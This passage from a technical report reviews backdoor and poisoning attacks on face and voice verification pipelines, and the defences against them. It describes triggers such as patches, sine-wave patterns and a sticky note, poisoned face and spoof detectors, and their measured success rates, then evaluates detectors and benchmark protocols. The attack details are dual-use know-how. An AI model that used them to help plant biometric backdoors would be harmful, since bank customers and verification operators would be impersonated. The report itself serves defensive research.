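The benign baseline was 10%. A perfect classifier would score the same if one in ten test photos showed the target, so some of the "successes" are probably correct answers. According to the paper's summary, every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but the white tape on DenseNet did not. The earrings did better than the tape on DenseNet, but the network's accuracy on ordinary photos fell to 63%.

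The earrings failed because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, the attack success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. The networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. A verification system that crops images tightly around the face might remove an earring entirely.

Poor picture quality was less of an obstacle. With sunglasses or a bandana as the trigger, the attack often worked even on photos too blurred, compressed or noisy for the network to classify reliably without a trigger. The attacker also didn't need photos of people wearing the object, because networks trained on digitally added sunglasses and bandanas responded about equally well to real ones.

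These results show that a camera doesn't necessarily destroy a trigger, but the set-up favoured the attacker. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos and showed the same ten people. The set-up also had no spoof check and no stored template to match.

### A test of complete systems

Le Roux and colleagues combined two face detectors, two spoof detectors and five extractors into 20 systems. They tested 15 attack scenarios, with at most one poisoned network per system. Their benchmark has 4,096 pictures of 256 people from CelebA-Spoof, a public collection of live and fake faces. Half of the pictures are fakes. Attacks on the spoof detector used the fakes, and all other attacks used the live pictures.

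The extractor attacks are the all-to-one backdoors described earlier, in which an accomplice enrols with the trigger. Attacks on the face detector work differently, and *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), by four of the same researchers, covers both kinds:

- In a face generation attack, the poisoned detector reports a face wherever the trigger appears. The system then crops out the trigger and processes it as a face. Two people who show the same trigger match because both crops contain the same pattern.
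- In a landmark shift attack, the detector finds the real face but marks its landmarks as if the face were turned by 30 degrees. Alignment "corrects" this and leaves the face crooked. The extractor had no such faces in its training and often gives two different crooked faces similar embeddings.

The survival rate is the product of the detector's average precision, the share of faces that pass the spoof check and the share of pairs that match. Each pair consists of pictures of two different people, both with the trigger. Average precision summarises how reliably the detector finds faces. It isn't exactly the share of faces found, but the difference matters little here because most values are close to 100%.

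For the landmark shift attack with a sine wave over the face, the calculation in one system is 0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 93.4%. That system uses MobileNetV1 as the face detector, AENet as the spoof detector and MobileFaceNet as the extractor. These are its main results:

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detector precision | Pass spoof check | Pairs match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, landmark shift | Sine wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
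| Spoof detector | Sine wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Extractor, poison-label | Sine wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Face detector, face generation | Half-transparent patch | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| None (FIBA) | Computed pattern | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |
| Extractor, poison-label | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The extractor turns out not to be the best network to poison, even though it is the one that tells people apart.

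The 82.5% survival rate for the poisoned spoof detector is the rate at which fakes of two different people pass the check and match each other. A more obvious use of such a backdoor is to hold up a photo of Ana with the trigger printed on it and claim to be Ana. That attack needs no accomplice, but the survival rate doesn't measure it.

### Why small patches do worse

Small patches fail mostly at the spoof check. AENet accepted 96.0% of ordinary live faces, 79.4% of live faces with the sine wave and 20.5% of live faces with the patch. When faces with the patch got through, 97.8% of pairs matched. The spoof check may reject the patch because a sharp-edged square on a face resembles the edge of a printed photo, though Le Roux and colleagues did not test this explanation.

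FIBA, in which an insider enrols wearing a computed pattern, has the same problem. Its survival rate of 23.6% is slightly higher than the patch's 19.8%, so poisoning the extractor did not give the attacker a higher success rate here. FIBA also needs no access to training data, which *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* presents as its main practical advantage over backdoors. Poisoning can, however, allow a smaller and less conspicuous trigger.

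The sine wave passes the spoof check more easily, but Le Roux and colleagues consider such patterns hard to produce on a real face. An attacker who can bypass the camera and feed doctored pictures directly into the system would not have this difficulty.

When a picture-quality check was added before the spoof check, the patch's survival rate rose to 51.3%, because the spoof detector accepted 59.4% of the remaining faces instead of 20.5%. The quality check rejected only 9.7% of faces, so even if the spoof detector would have rejected all of them, removing them would have raised its acceptance rate only to about 23%. Something else must have changed between the two tests, so their results can't be used to judge whether a quality check helps.

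### One spoof detector stops the strongest attack

The table gives the lowest and highest survival rates for each spoof detector across the ten systems that use it. The second spoof detector is MobileNetV2.

| Attack | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark shift, sine wave | 81.7% to 93.9% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Face generation, sine wave | 68.3% to 72.3% | 72.9% to 84.1% |
| Poisoned spoof detector, sine wave | 19.3% to 91.5% | 18.5% to 84.9% |
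| Poisoned extractor, sine wave | 35.9% to 78.3% | 34.8% to 68.6% |
| Poisoned extractor, small patch | 17.7% to 19.9% | 19.8% to 20.8% |
| FIBA | 21.9% to 23.8% | 24.3% to 26.3% |

MobileNetV2 rejects nearly all the crooked faces, which otherwise had the highest survival rate of any attack in the study. It also rejects about 15% of ordinary live faces, compared with 4% for AENet. The face generation attack with the sine wave survives slightly more often against MobileNetV2 than against AENet.

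Both spoof detectors are simple classifiers that sort pictures into live and fake. Le Roux and colleagues name this as one of the study's main limitations; they had no access to the more advanced methods and private data that companies use.

### How much of the survival comes from poisoning?

Ordinary strangers also get through these systems. In the system with MobileFaceNet, 3.7% of pairs of different people matched without a trigger or any poisoning. Multiplying by the other two stages gives a survival rate of 0.992 × 0.960 × 0.037 = 3.5%. With RobFaceNet as the extractor, 14.0% of such pairs matched, and the same calculation gives 13.3%. The patch backdoor's 19.9% on that system is therefore not much higher than the 13.3% for strangers. Because the thresholds are so lax, the study can't show how the attacks would do at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000.

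The paper's final version labels these clean figures as false rejection rates, but the first version labels them as false match rates. False match rate fits the data better, because the figure was 99.6% for a network that had collapsed and matched any two faces. The 38.8% for the IRSE50 network with the clean-label patch backdoor is therefore probably the share of strangers it accepted, rather than the share of genuine users it rejected.

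The sine wave needs a further control because it can make faces match on an unpoisoned extractor. Le Roux and colleagues did not report a system with the wave and no poisoned network, but their results allow an estimate. It multiplies the detector's precision and the spoof detector's acceptance rate for live faces with the wave by the match rate on the unpoisoned extractor:

| Extractor | Wave, nothing poisoned (estimate) | Wave, extractor poisoned | Wave, landmark shift |
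|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 16% | 35.9% | 92.3% |
| ResNet50 | 48% | 71.5% | 93.0% |
| GhostFaceNet | 50% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| MobileFaceNet | 67% | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| RobFaceNet | 71% | 71.6% | 93.9% |

The estimate is rough because the match rates come from pictures of fakes, and the wave's strength may differ between the attacks. Still, poisoning the extractor seems to have added only about four percentage points on MobileFaceNet and almost nothing on RobFaceNet. The landmark shift adds much more, especially on IRSE50, which is good evidence that poisoning the face detector works when the spoof check is AENet.

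### The accomplice has to get through too

The survival rate covers only the attacker's visit, but the accomplice also has to pass the detector and the spoof check at enrolment. As in the earlier example, squaring the first two factors gives the chance that both visits work on the first try, if the two passages are independent and equally likely:

| Attack | Passage counted once, as in the paper | Passage counted twice |
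|---|---|---|
| Landmark shift, sine wave | 93.4% | 88.8% |
| Poisoned spoof detector, sine wave | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| Poisoned extractor, sine wave | 71.3% | 53.3% |
| FIBA | 23.6% | 5.7% |
| Poisoned extractor, small patch | 19.8% | 4.0% |

The correction hardly affects the landmark shift but cuts the patch attack's success rate to about a fifth. The two passages may tend to succeed or fail together, for example because the camera is the same. The patch attack's chance of success would then lie between 4.0% and 19.8%.

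The lower figure matters less if an accomplice can keep trying to enrol. With a 20% chance of passing each time, enrolment would take about five attempts on average. A bank that limits or supervises enrolment would therefore make the attack considerably harder, even without changing login.

### Printed patterns and a sticky note

Le Roux and colleagues added all the benchmark's triggers to the pictures digitally, but they also ran small webcam tests. Printed triggers for the face generation attack worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95% if both people managed to enrol and log in with the pattern. In the landmark shift attack, the landmarks flickered between their correct and shifted positions, and the researchers calculated no survival rate.

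For the extractor, Le Roux and colleagues photographed a beige sticky note from 20 angles, pasted the photos into training pictures and trained a MobileFaceNet, which matched every pair in digital tests. They then photographed ten people with the note nine times over two days. About 70% of pairs still matched when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20% did when the pictures came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to most attacks, since an accomplice would usually enrol well before the attacker's visit. Both figures are rough, because ten people can form only five pairs that have nobody in common.

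The note also stopped working when a hand hid two or more of its sides, when someone drew on it in certain ways, or when squeezing it made the lighting on it uneven.

The same-day result suggests that digital tests can also understate an attack. The sticky-note system used AENet, which must have accepted at least about 70% of the pictures for that many pairs to pass. In the benchmark, AENet accepted only 20.5% of faces with a digitally added patch. A real object may look less fake than a pasted square, although the two triggers also differed in other ways.

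### Poisoning a spoof detector with normal-looking faces

In Le Roux and colleagues' attack on the spoof detector, the poisoned pictures are fakes with a trigger and the label "live", both of which a reviewer could notice. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes a version that is harder to spot. The attacker chooses one picture of a fake, such as a face on a screen, as the trigger. A neural network hides that picture's facial features in pictures of live people, with only tiny visible changes around the eyes and mouth. The altered pictures replace some of the live ones in the training data and keep their correct label, "live". The attack succeeds if the trained detector accepts the chosen fake as live.

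The researchers tested the attack on two spoof detectors, STDN and PatchNet, and two public video collections, SiW and OULU-NPU. The error rate in the table is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of fakes accepted, counting only the type of fake that was accepted most often.

| Detector and test | Injection rate | Error before | Error after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN on SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
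| PatchNet on SiW, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet on OULU-NPU, different cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

STDN's error rate rose by half, which an operator might notice, although the researchers describe this as almost no change. PatchNet is better evidence for a hidden backdoor, since its error rate fell slightly. The attack didn't work everywhere. On SiW's test of poses and expressions, for example, the researchers could not raise STDN's attack success rate without making the detector less accurate.

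The amount of poison needed is a serious obstacle, because an attacker would have to replace half or more of the live pictures. The patch backdoor in an extractor needed only 0.05% of the training data. A supplier who provides most of a company's live faces could do this, but someone who contributes a few pictures could not.

If the attack worked in a complete system, an attacker could harm an honest customer, such as Ana, without needing an accomplice. The trigger could be a picture of Ana on a screen, which an unpoisoned extractor would correctly match to her template. However, the researchers tested only the spoof detector and measured success on the chosen trigger picture. A real attacker would have to show the fake to a new camera, under different lighting, and have it accepted again.

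## How well do defences work, and how are they scored?

Some defences catch most triggered samples, but they often raise false alarms on honest users. Model pairing, a defence designed for embedding networks, missed 22% of triggered samples on average when it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures, and 4% when it wrongly flagged 5%. Several other defences have results only for closed-set classifiers, and their papers rarely report all the numbers a bank would need.

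### Three scores

Suppose a bank adds a detector that checks every new picture for signs of a backdoor. A tester makes 1,000 attack trials, in which Ben shows his trigger and claims to be Ana, and 10,000 honest logins. The detector flags 800 of the attack trials and 100 of the honest logins, and the system rejects whatever the detector flags:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
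| Attack trials accepted, out of 1,000 | 900 | 180 |
| Honest logins rejected, out of 10,000 | 200 | 298 |

The test gives three scores:

- The detection rate is 80% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything detects every attack.
- The remaining attack success rate (ASR) is 18%.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) for honest users rises from 2% to 2.98%.

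The first score doesn't determine the second, because the remaining ASR depends on which attacks the detector missed. The detector missed 200 attack trials, and 100 attack trials would have failed even without a detector. If those 100 are among the 200 it missed, the remaining ASR is 10%. If the detector caught all 100, the remaining ASR is 20%. The 18% in the table assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the attack would have failed anyway.

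A defence that cleans the training data raises no alarms at login, so testers train a network on the cleaned data and measure its attack success rate (ASR) and false non-match rate (FNMR). The amount of data discarded also matters. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested defences on pictures of objects. Two defences both reduced an attack's ASR to 5%, but one discarded about 900 of the 50,000 training pictures and the other about 20,000. A third defence, FLARE, left three backdoors with ASRs of 7% to 10%, but the network's ordinary accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

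### Why many methods need a list of classes

A defender may be able to inspect the training data, the network's weights or the samples that arrive in use. Standard methods exist for all three situations:

- Activation clustering inspects training data. It splits the network's internal responses to each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious.
- Neural Cleanse inspects the network. For each class, it computes a small change that makes pictures of anything else fall into that class. An unusually small change suggests a trigger.
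- STRIP inspects arriving samples. It disturbs a picture in many ways and checks whether the predicted class varies. With a strong trigger, the prediction hardly changes.

All three use the classes of a closed-set classifier, but an embedding network is used without class outputs. Unnervik and colleagues list ten earlier detection methods and find no open-set evaluation for any of them.

A defender who searched for a trigger leading to each stored template, instead of each class, would never finish, because new customers keep enrolling. One-to-one backdoors make the search much longer, because the trigger works only on the impostor's face. With 10,000 people, the defender would have to search nearly 100 million impostor-target pairs instead of 10,000 targets. Unnervik and colleagues raise the same objection to FeatureRE, which assumes an all-to-one backdoor.

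### Comparing the embeddings of two networks

Model pairing avoids the search by running every picture through two networks. If only one has a backdoor, that network should place Ben's triggered face near Ana, while the other should place it near Ben.

The two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges people in its own way. Earlier research had found that a linear map can translate approximately between the embeddings of different face networks, and Unnervik and colleagues use such a map:

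e_t = We_p + c

- e_p is the embedding from the first network, which they call the probe model.
- W is a matrix and c a list of numbers, both learned from ordinary pictures.
- e_t is the translated embedding.

The score is the cosine similarity between e_t and the second network's embedding of the same picture. A score below a set limit raises an alarm.

In a two-dimensional example, the first network places Ana at (0, 1) and Ben at (−1, 0), while the second places Ana at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1). Mapping (x, y) to (y, −x) converts the first network's positions into the second's. When Ben shows his trigger, the first network, which has the backdoor, outputs Ana's position, (0, 1). The map turns this into (1, 0), but the second network still outputs (0, 1) for Ben. The score is therefore 0 instead of 1, and the detector flags the picture.

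To learn the map, Unnervik and colleagues needed only about 13,000 pictures from FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 face pictures without names. Training took seconds on one consumer graphics card. The defender doesn't need access to either network's weights or training data, and doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like.

### What model pairing caught

The test used FaceNets with one-to-one backdoors, clean FaceNets and a clean network from InsightFace, a public software project. The researchers set the detector's limit so that it flagged 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary FFHQ pictures, then presented the impostors' triggered pictures. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that the detector missed. Paired values are for the two directions of translation.

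| Pair | Trigger | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | Large | 14.48%, 43.31% | 0.56%, 1.54% | 0.00%, 0.00% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | Small | 47.40%, 36.96% | 11.10%, 13.21% | 4.22%, 4.43% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | Large | 75.60%, 91.25% | 36.63%, 49.30% | 1.93%, 12.78% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | Small | 80.03%, 77.17% | 33.16%, 32.38% | 4.88%, 6.55% |
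| Two backdoored FaceNets | Large | 76.53% | 31.17% | 1.99% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | Small | 42.88% | 12.24% | 3.61% |

When the false alarm rate was 1%, the detector missed between 0.56% and 49.30% of triggered pictures, with an average of 22.13%. At a 5% rate, it missed at most 12.78%. At a 0.1% rate, it missed more than half on average, which Unnervik and colleagues consider unusable.

The best results come from pairing a backdoored FaceNet with a clean one of the same design, trained on the same dataset, but a buyer who had that clean network could use it instead of the suspect one. The InsightFace pairs are closer to what a buyer would have, and they had an average miss rate of 38% at a 1% false alarm rate.

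The last two rows of the table show that model pairing also worked when both networks had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different. This contradicts Le Roux and colleagues' statement that the method needs at least one network known to be clean. The defender does need a trusted network to work out which of the two has the backdoor, because an alarm on its own shows only that the embeddings differ. The alarm also gives the investigator the suspicious picture and the two identities involved.

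This was an open-set test in the sense that it compared embeddings, but the impostors and targets were in FaceNet's training data. Unnervik and colleagues also did not compare the triggered pictures with stored templates, so the detector's miss rates are not the attack success rates that remain after the defence. A picture that the detector misses might still fail to match the target.

### What the alarms cost

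A bank with 10,000 honest logins a day would get about 10, 100 or 500 false alarms daily at the three settings. If it also faced one triggered attack a day, then with the average miss rates only about one alarm in 130 would be real at the 1% setting, and one in 520 at the 5% setting. Staff could hardly investigate them all, so the bank would probably ask flagged users for a PIN.

If the bank rejected flagged users outright, the 5% setting would use up the entire FNMR that NIST recommends as a maximum. A system with an FNMR of 2% would then turn away

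1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

of honest users, if the two kinds of rejection are independent. False alarms matter less for the template-poisoning detector described earlier, because it blocks only the update.

The real number of alarms could be higher, because the limits come from FFHQ, while a bank's pictures come from its own cameras and customers. At the 5% setting, clean pairs flagged up to 31% of triggered pictures from another collection. If the change of collection caused much of this, an honest user in front of an unfamiliar camera could set off an alarm just as easily. The bank would have to set the limit using its own pictures.

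### Are stronger backdoors easier to detect?

Unnervik and colleagues tested the detector only on networks whose backdoors had trained well. They suspect that the better a backdoor works, the easier it is to detect. A perfect backdoor gives the impostor exactly the target's embedding, so the two networks' embeddings of the impostor are as far apart as those of two strangers. A weak backdoor moves the embedding less, so the similarity score between the two networks' embeddings is higher.

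The argument is sensible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the selection removed the weak backdoors. The remaining networks don't show the expected pattern either. The large trigger was far more reliable in training, yet at a 1% false alarm rate the detector missed slightly more pictures with the large trigger (24% on average) than with the small one (20%). Unnervik and colleagues leave the question to future work with better backdoors.

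If they are right, an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to make the backdoor weaker. Assume that Ben's and Ana's embeddings are at right angles and that the translation is perfect. If the backdoored network gives Ben's triggered face a similarity of t to Ana's template, its similarity a to Ben's own embedding can be as high as

a = √(1 − t²)

Ben needs only enough similarity to pass the match threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a is 0.71, which is low enough that the detector would probably notice. With a threshold of 0.3, a is 0.95, which may be hard to tell from the ordinary differences between two networks. In this model, a stricter match threshold also makes the backdoor easier to detect.

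Unnervik and colleagues also consider whether an attacker could get around the defence by planting the same backdoor in both networks. They argue that this would be difficult because the networks can come from different suppliers. The argument is good if the attacker is a dishonest contractor, but weaker if the attacker poisons a public picture collection, because both suppliers may have trained on it. The paper does not test either kind of attacker.

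Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors as well, but did not test this. The detector would have two chances to catch the attack, since the accomplice also has to show the trigger at enrolment.

### Removing the poison during training

Le Roux and colleagues tested Early Identity Pruning, a defence for the developer who trains the network. It relies on their observation that a network trained from scratch usually learns to match faces with the trigger before it learns to recognise ordinary people. Every 500 batches, the method removes from the training data the person whom the network currently recognises best, until ten people have been removed. The published pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy instead, so a developer who copied it would remove the wrong people.

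In a test on five embedding networks with all-to-one backdoors, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero after batch 3,000. By then the defence had removed six people, presumably including the poisoned identity. The finished networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones, even though the defence also removed nine honest people from a dataset of thousands.

The attack success rate in this test counts matches between embeddings, as a verification system does. The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about the defence, but one of the study's attacks looks able to evade it. Poisoning with shuffled names, which also produced an all-to-one backdoor, spreads the triggered faces over many people, so removing ten of those people from the training data would leave most of the poison.

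Early Identity Pruning also depends on training from scratch. Le Roux and colleagues made their main backdoors by fine-tuning clean networks, which already recognised the honest people well, so learning speed might not identify the poisoned identity in those networks.

They also recommend training on many people and limiting the number of pictures of each. Their patch attack failed when only 0.01% of the training pictures were poisoned. In a collection of 5 million, 0.01% is 500 pictures, so a limit of 500 per person would keep the poison under any one name at the level where the attack failed. The limit wouldn't stop poisoning with shuffled names or a one-to-one attack like the one on FaceNet, which adds only a few dozen pictures under the target's name.

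Le Roux and colleagues suggest using existing classifier defences for spoof detectors. These defences fit better there because a spoof detector has a fixed list of classes, live and fake.

Another method for cleaning training data, Han and colleagues' SAGE, starts with a few pictures that an expert has identified as clean or poisoned. It flags training pictures that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. For ten classes of objects, it needed only two clean pictures per class and two poisoned ones. It reduced the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 13%, but three others still worked 27% to 46% of the time.

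The clean examples had to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them without regard to class, the method discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200. For a face collection with 10,000 people, experts would have to inspect 20,000 pictures, at two per person. The tests used closed-set classifiers. Han and colleagues discuss attackers who adapt to the method but did not test it against them.

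### Asking vision-language models to spot triggers

*From Detection to Correction* replaces the expert with five vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words. The models, all available in 2025, were Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. The researchers asked each model to look for oddities such as stickers, unnatural make-up and digitally inserted accessories. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three models reported something suspicious.

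| Collection | Poisoned pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (celebrities) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

The abstract reports 100% accuracy without any loss on clean images, but the vote wrongly flagged 1.2% to 5.6% of clean images. A quick reader could also misread the paper's tables, because "true positive" there means a clean image recognised as clean.

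With only 27 poisoned face pictures, a detector that catches all of them could have a true detection rate as low as about 88%, even if the pictures were independent. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on either face collection, so the vote was not the best choice for these pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 43 of the 90 clean celebrity pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones.

After detection, the method adjusts the pixels of each flagged picture until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name. This repair succeeded with every poisoned picture, but the result is less impressive because the method could change a pixel's brightness by up to 55% of the full range on PubFig and 66% on LFW. With that much freedom, an optimiser can make a classifier give almost any name to any face. The repair also needs a clean classifier, although the researchers assume that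 the defender has no verified clean data.

Repair is even harder to justify at login, because the system is still trying to establish the correct name. If Ben claimed to be Ana and the system adjusted his picture towards her name, it would help him pass as her.

The researchers designed the method for one-to-many identification and tested it on classifiers. In the main results, a repair counts as a success if the clean classifier names the picture correctly. This doesn't measure how often an attack would work after training on the repaired pictures. The main results also don't cover an attacker who chooses a trigger to get past the models. Ordinary glasses, photographed on a real face, would be an obvious choice because nothing in the picture would look unnatural.

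### Searching a network for its trigger

A buyer who has only the finished network can check it for signs of a backdoor. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, a 2022 conference paper, presents an early method for face recognition. According to Unnervik and colleagues' comparison of methods, it needs the network's weights, clean training data and other networks known to be clean. Someone who downloads a network rarely has all of these. The paper also treats face recognition as closed-set classification.

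Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, try to recover the object that activates the backdoor. Their method has two steps:

1. Compute a pattern that makes the network give the target's name to many different faces. The pattern usually doesn't look like a real object.
2. Compare the pattern with pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks and other accessories, paste each candidate onto faces where it fits best, and count how often the network names the target.

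The method was tested on 50 classifiers trained with different accessories as triggers. Its top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a simple search that tried every object in many positions. With 101 unrelated objects added to the candidates, the rates fell to 68% for the method and 38% for the simple search. Triggers made of two objects were much harder to identify. In a test on ten networks, the method's rate was 20% and the simple search's was 0%.

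In these tests, the defender already knows that there is a backdoor and whom it impersonates. When Raj and colleagues used the method to decide whether a network had a backdoor, it flagged half of the ten clean networks. They suggest that these networks contain accidental backdoors, which is possible, since a clean classifier may well associate a red hat with someone who often wears one. Even so, a buyer who relied on the method would have to reject half of all honest suppliers. The paper reports a detection rate of 94% for the ten poisoned networks, which can't be a simple count out of ten.

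Raj and colleagues tested the method on closed-set classifiers, and it would need major changes to work for verification. Its first step looks for one pattern that works on many faces, so it could easily miss a one-to-one trigger that works only on the impostor. The team also did not test the method against an attacker who knows how it works and chooses an object unlike any in the defender's collection.

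### Checking voice accounts

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, look for poisoned accounts before a voice network trains on them. In one attack, the attacker raises the pitch of speech and adds a short, high-pitched tone as the trigger. In a second, the attacker replaces half of the recordings in another person's account with their own.

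The defence has two stages. The first measures pitch and high-frequency energy, and marks each account as legitimate, triggered or deferred for manual review. The second uses a neural network to classify recordings as legitimate, triggered or attacked, then labels each account by majority vote.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that the first stage missed no triggered accounts, but it also caused extra work:

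| Collection | Honest accounts accepted | Wrongly marked as triggered | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | 852 | 28 | 59 |
| LibriSpeech | 1,966 | 30 | 112 |

The deferred accounts belong mostly to honest users. If all of them do, the first stage fails to clear about 9% of honest accounts on VoxCeleb and 7% on LibriSpeech. With 10,000 new customers, staff would have to check roughly 700 to 900 accounts, once each rather than at every login.

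According to the paper, the defence reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 95–100% to between 4.17% and 15.22%, but these two ranges measure different things. The first comes from another group's study, in which an attack succeeded when a speech network responded to the trigger. The other appears to be the share of triggered accounts that the defence's second stage misses, since the authors put its chance of catching one at about 85% to 96%. They ran no trials in which an impostor tried to pass as an enrolled customer, so the ASR that remains in a verification system is unknown.

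The samples are also small. The VoxCeleb test included 204 accounts. If 5% of them were triggered, as in the whole collection, that is about ten accounts, and one account more or less would change the reported 11.11% by about ten percentage points.

The detector looks for one kind of trigger, so an attacker who knew about it could use another, such as keyboard clicks or their own voice. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test this. Their high-frequency measure also uses sound above 4 kHz, which a traditional telephone line doesn't carry, so a bank that enrols customers by phone would lose part of the detector's evidence.

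## What experiment would compare attacks and defences fairly?

A fair experiment tests every attack on the same pairs of people, with the same amount of poison, the same trigger size and the same false match rate (FMR). It also counts every network trained, including those where the attack fails. None of the biometric studies described so far does all of this. Benchmarks for ordinary image classifiers show how much test conditions can matter.

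### Uneven conditions change the ranking

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared six poisoning attacks under common conditions. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger. The attacker alters some training pictures so that the network misclassifies one particular picture. These are their success rates on two collections of small pictures of objects, when the attacker knew the network:

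| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 49% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 14% |

With 100 trials per figure, the difference on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because two equally good attacks would differ by that much about 8% of the time. The difference on TinyImageNet is far too large to be chance. Researchers who tested only on CIFAR-10 might still have recommended the attack that does much worse on TinyImageNet. The networks and the number of poisoned pictures also differed between the two tests, so the results don't show which change mattered.

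Ordinary training choices also had large effects on attack success. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. With more typical training, including random flips and crops of the images, the rates fell to 51% and 19%.

The ranking of defences can also change with the poisoning rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, tested 15 defences on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 13% with the defence CBD and 21% with NAD. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it was 38% with CBD and 25% with NAD.

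A shared benchmark allows a fair comparison only if its settings do not favour some methods over others. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides common code for 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) identifies a problem in the training schedules of three of the attacks. The original schedules lowered the learning rate, the size of each training step, at set points in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes through the data. The benchmark stopped after 100 passes, before the first of those points, so the networks trained with these attacks were less accurate than the others before any defence was applied.

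Xu and colleagues then changed only the schedule and ran three defences on networks with practically no poison:

| Training recipe | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Defences add 1.84 points of accuracy | Defences cost 0.78 points |
| BadNets | Defences add 2.08 points | Defences cost 0.50 points |

One line in a settings file therefore determined whether the defences seemed to improve a network or damage it. This distorted comparisons between attacks, but it didn't change the ranking of defences tested against the same attack, because they all started from the same network.

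The newer benchmarks *BackFed* (2025) and *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) cover federated learning, in which several parties train a network together without pooling their data. As of early December 2026, there is no known standard benchmark for backdoors in biometric verification.

### A protocol for a one-to-one attack

Most of the rules below already exist, but biometric testers and backdoor researchers developed them separately. This report combines them and adds the rules marked "proposed".

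| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker controls | Established in backdoor research |
| Use different people for training, threshold-setting and testing | Established in biometric testing |
| Set the threshold at a stated FMR before any attack trial | Established in biometric testing |
| Reset the threshold for each poisoned network | Proposed |
| Give every attack the same random pairs | Established in classifier benchmarks |
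| Report similar-looking pairs separately | Proposed |
| Fix the poison, trigger size and training | Established in classifier benchmarks |
| Train several networks and report them all | Recommended for classifiers, often skipped |
| Test on new captures | Established in biometric testing, rare for backdoors |
| Run defences on unpoisoned networks and against an attacker who knows them | Recommended for classifiers, often skipped |
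| Compare detectors at equal false-alarm rates | Established for detectors in general |

The description of the attacker should include how many pictures they can add, whether they choose the labels, what they know about the network, whether they have pictures of the target, and how many networks they may train. Suppose a recipe produces a working backdoor 40% of the time, which is the success rate for a data supplier who gets one chance. A contractor who can train five networks and deliver the best one succeeds 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time, so the two results belong in separate tables.

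### Keep the groups of people apart

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, use a good experimental design to follow, although they study how to make a face network forget chosen people. They trained on 100,000 people, set the threshold on 35,850 others, and tested on people from neither group.

A one-to-one attack needs an exception to this separation, because without pictures of the target the network may not learn where the target's template will be. A tester can draw the impostor and the target from the test group and let the attacker add some pictures of them to the training data. The templates and probes for these two people then come from other pictures, and everyone else in the test stays out of the training data. The tester can also run a version without pictures of the target to find out whether the attack needs them.

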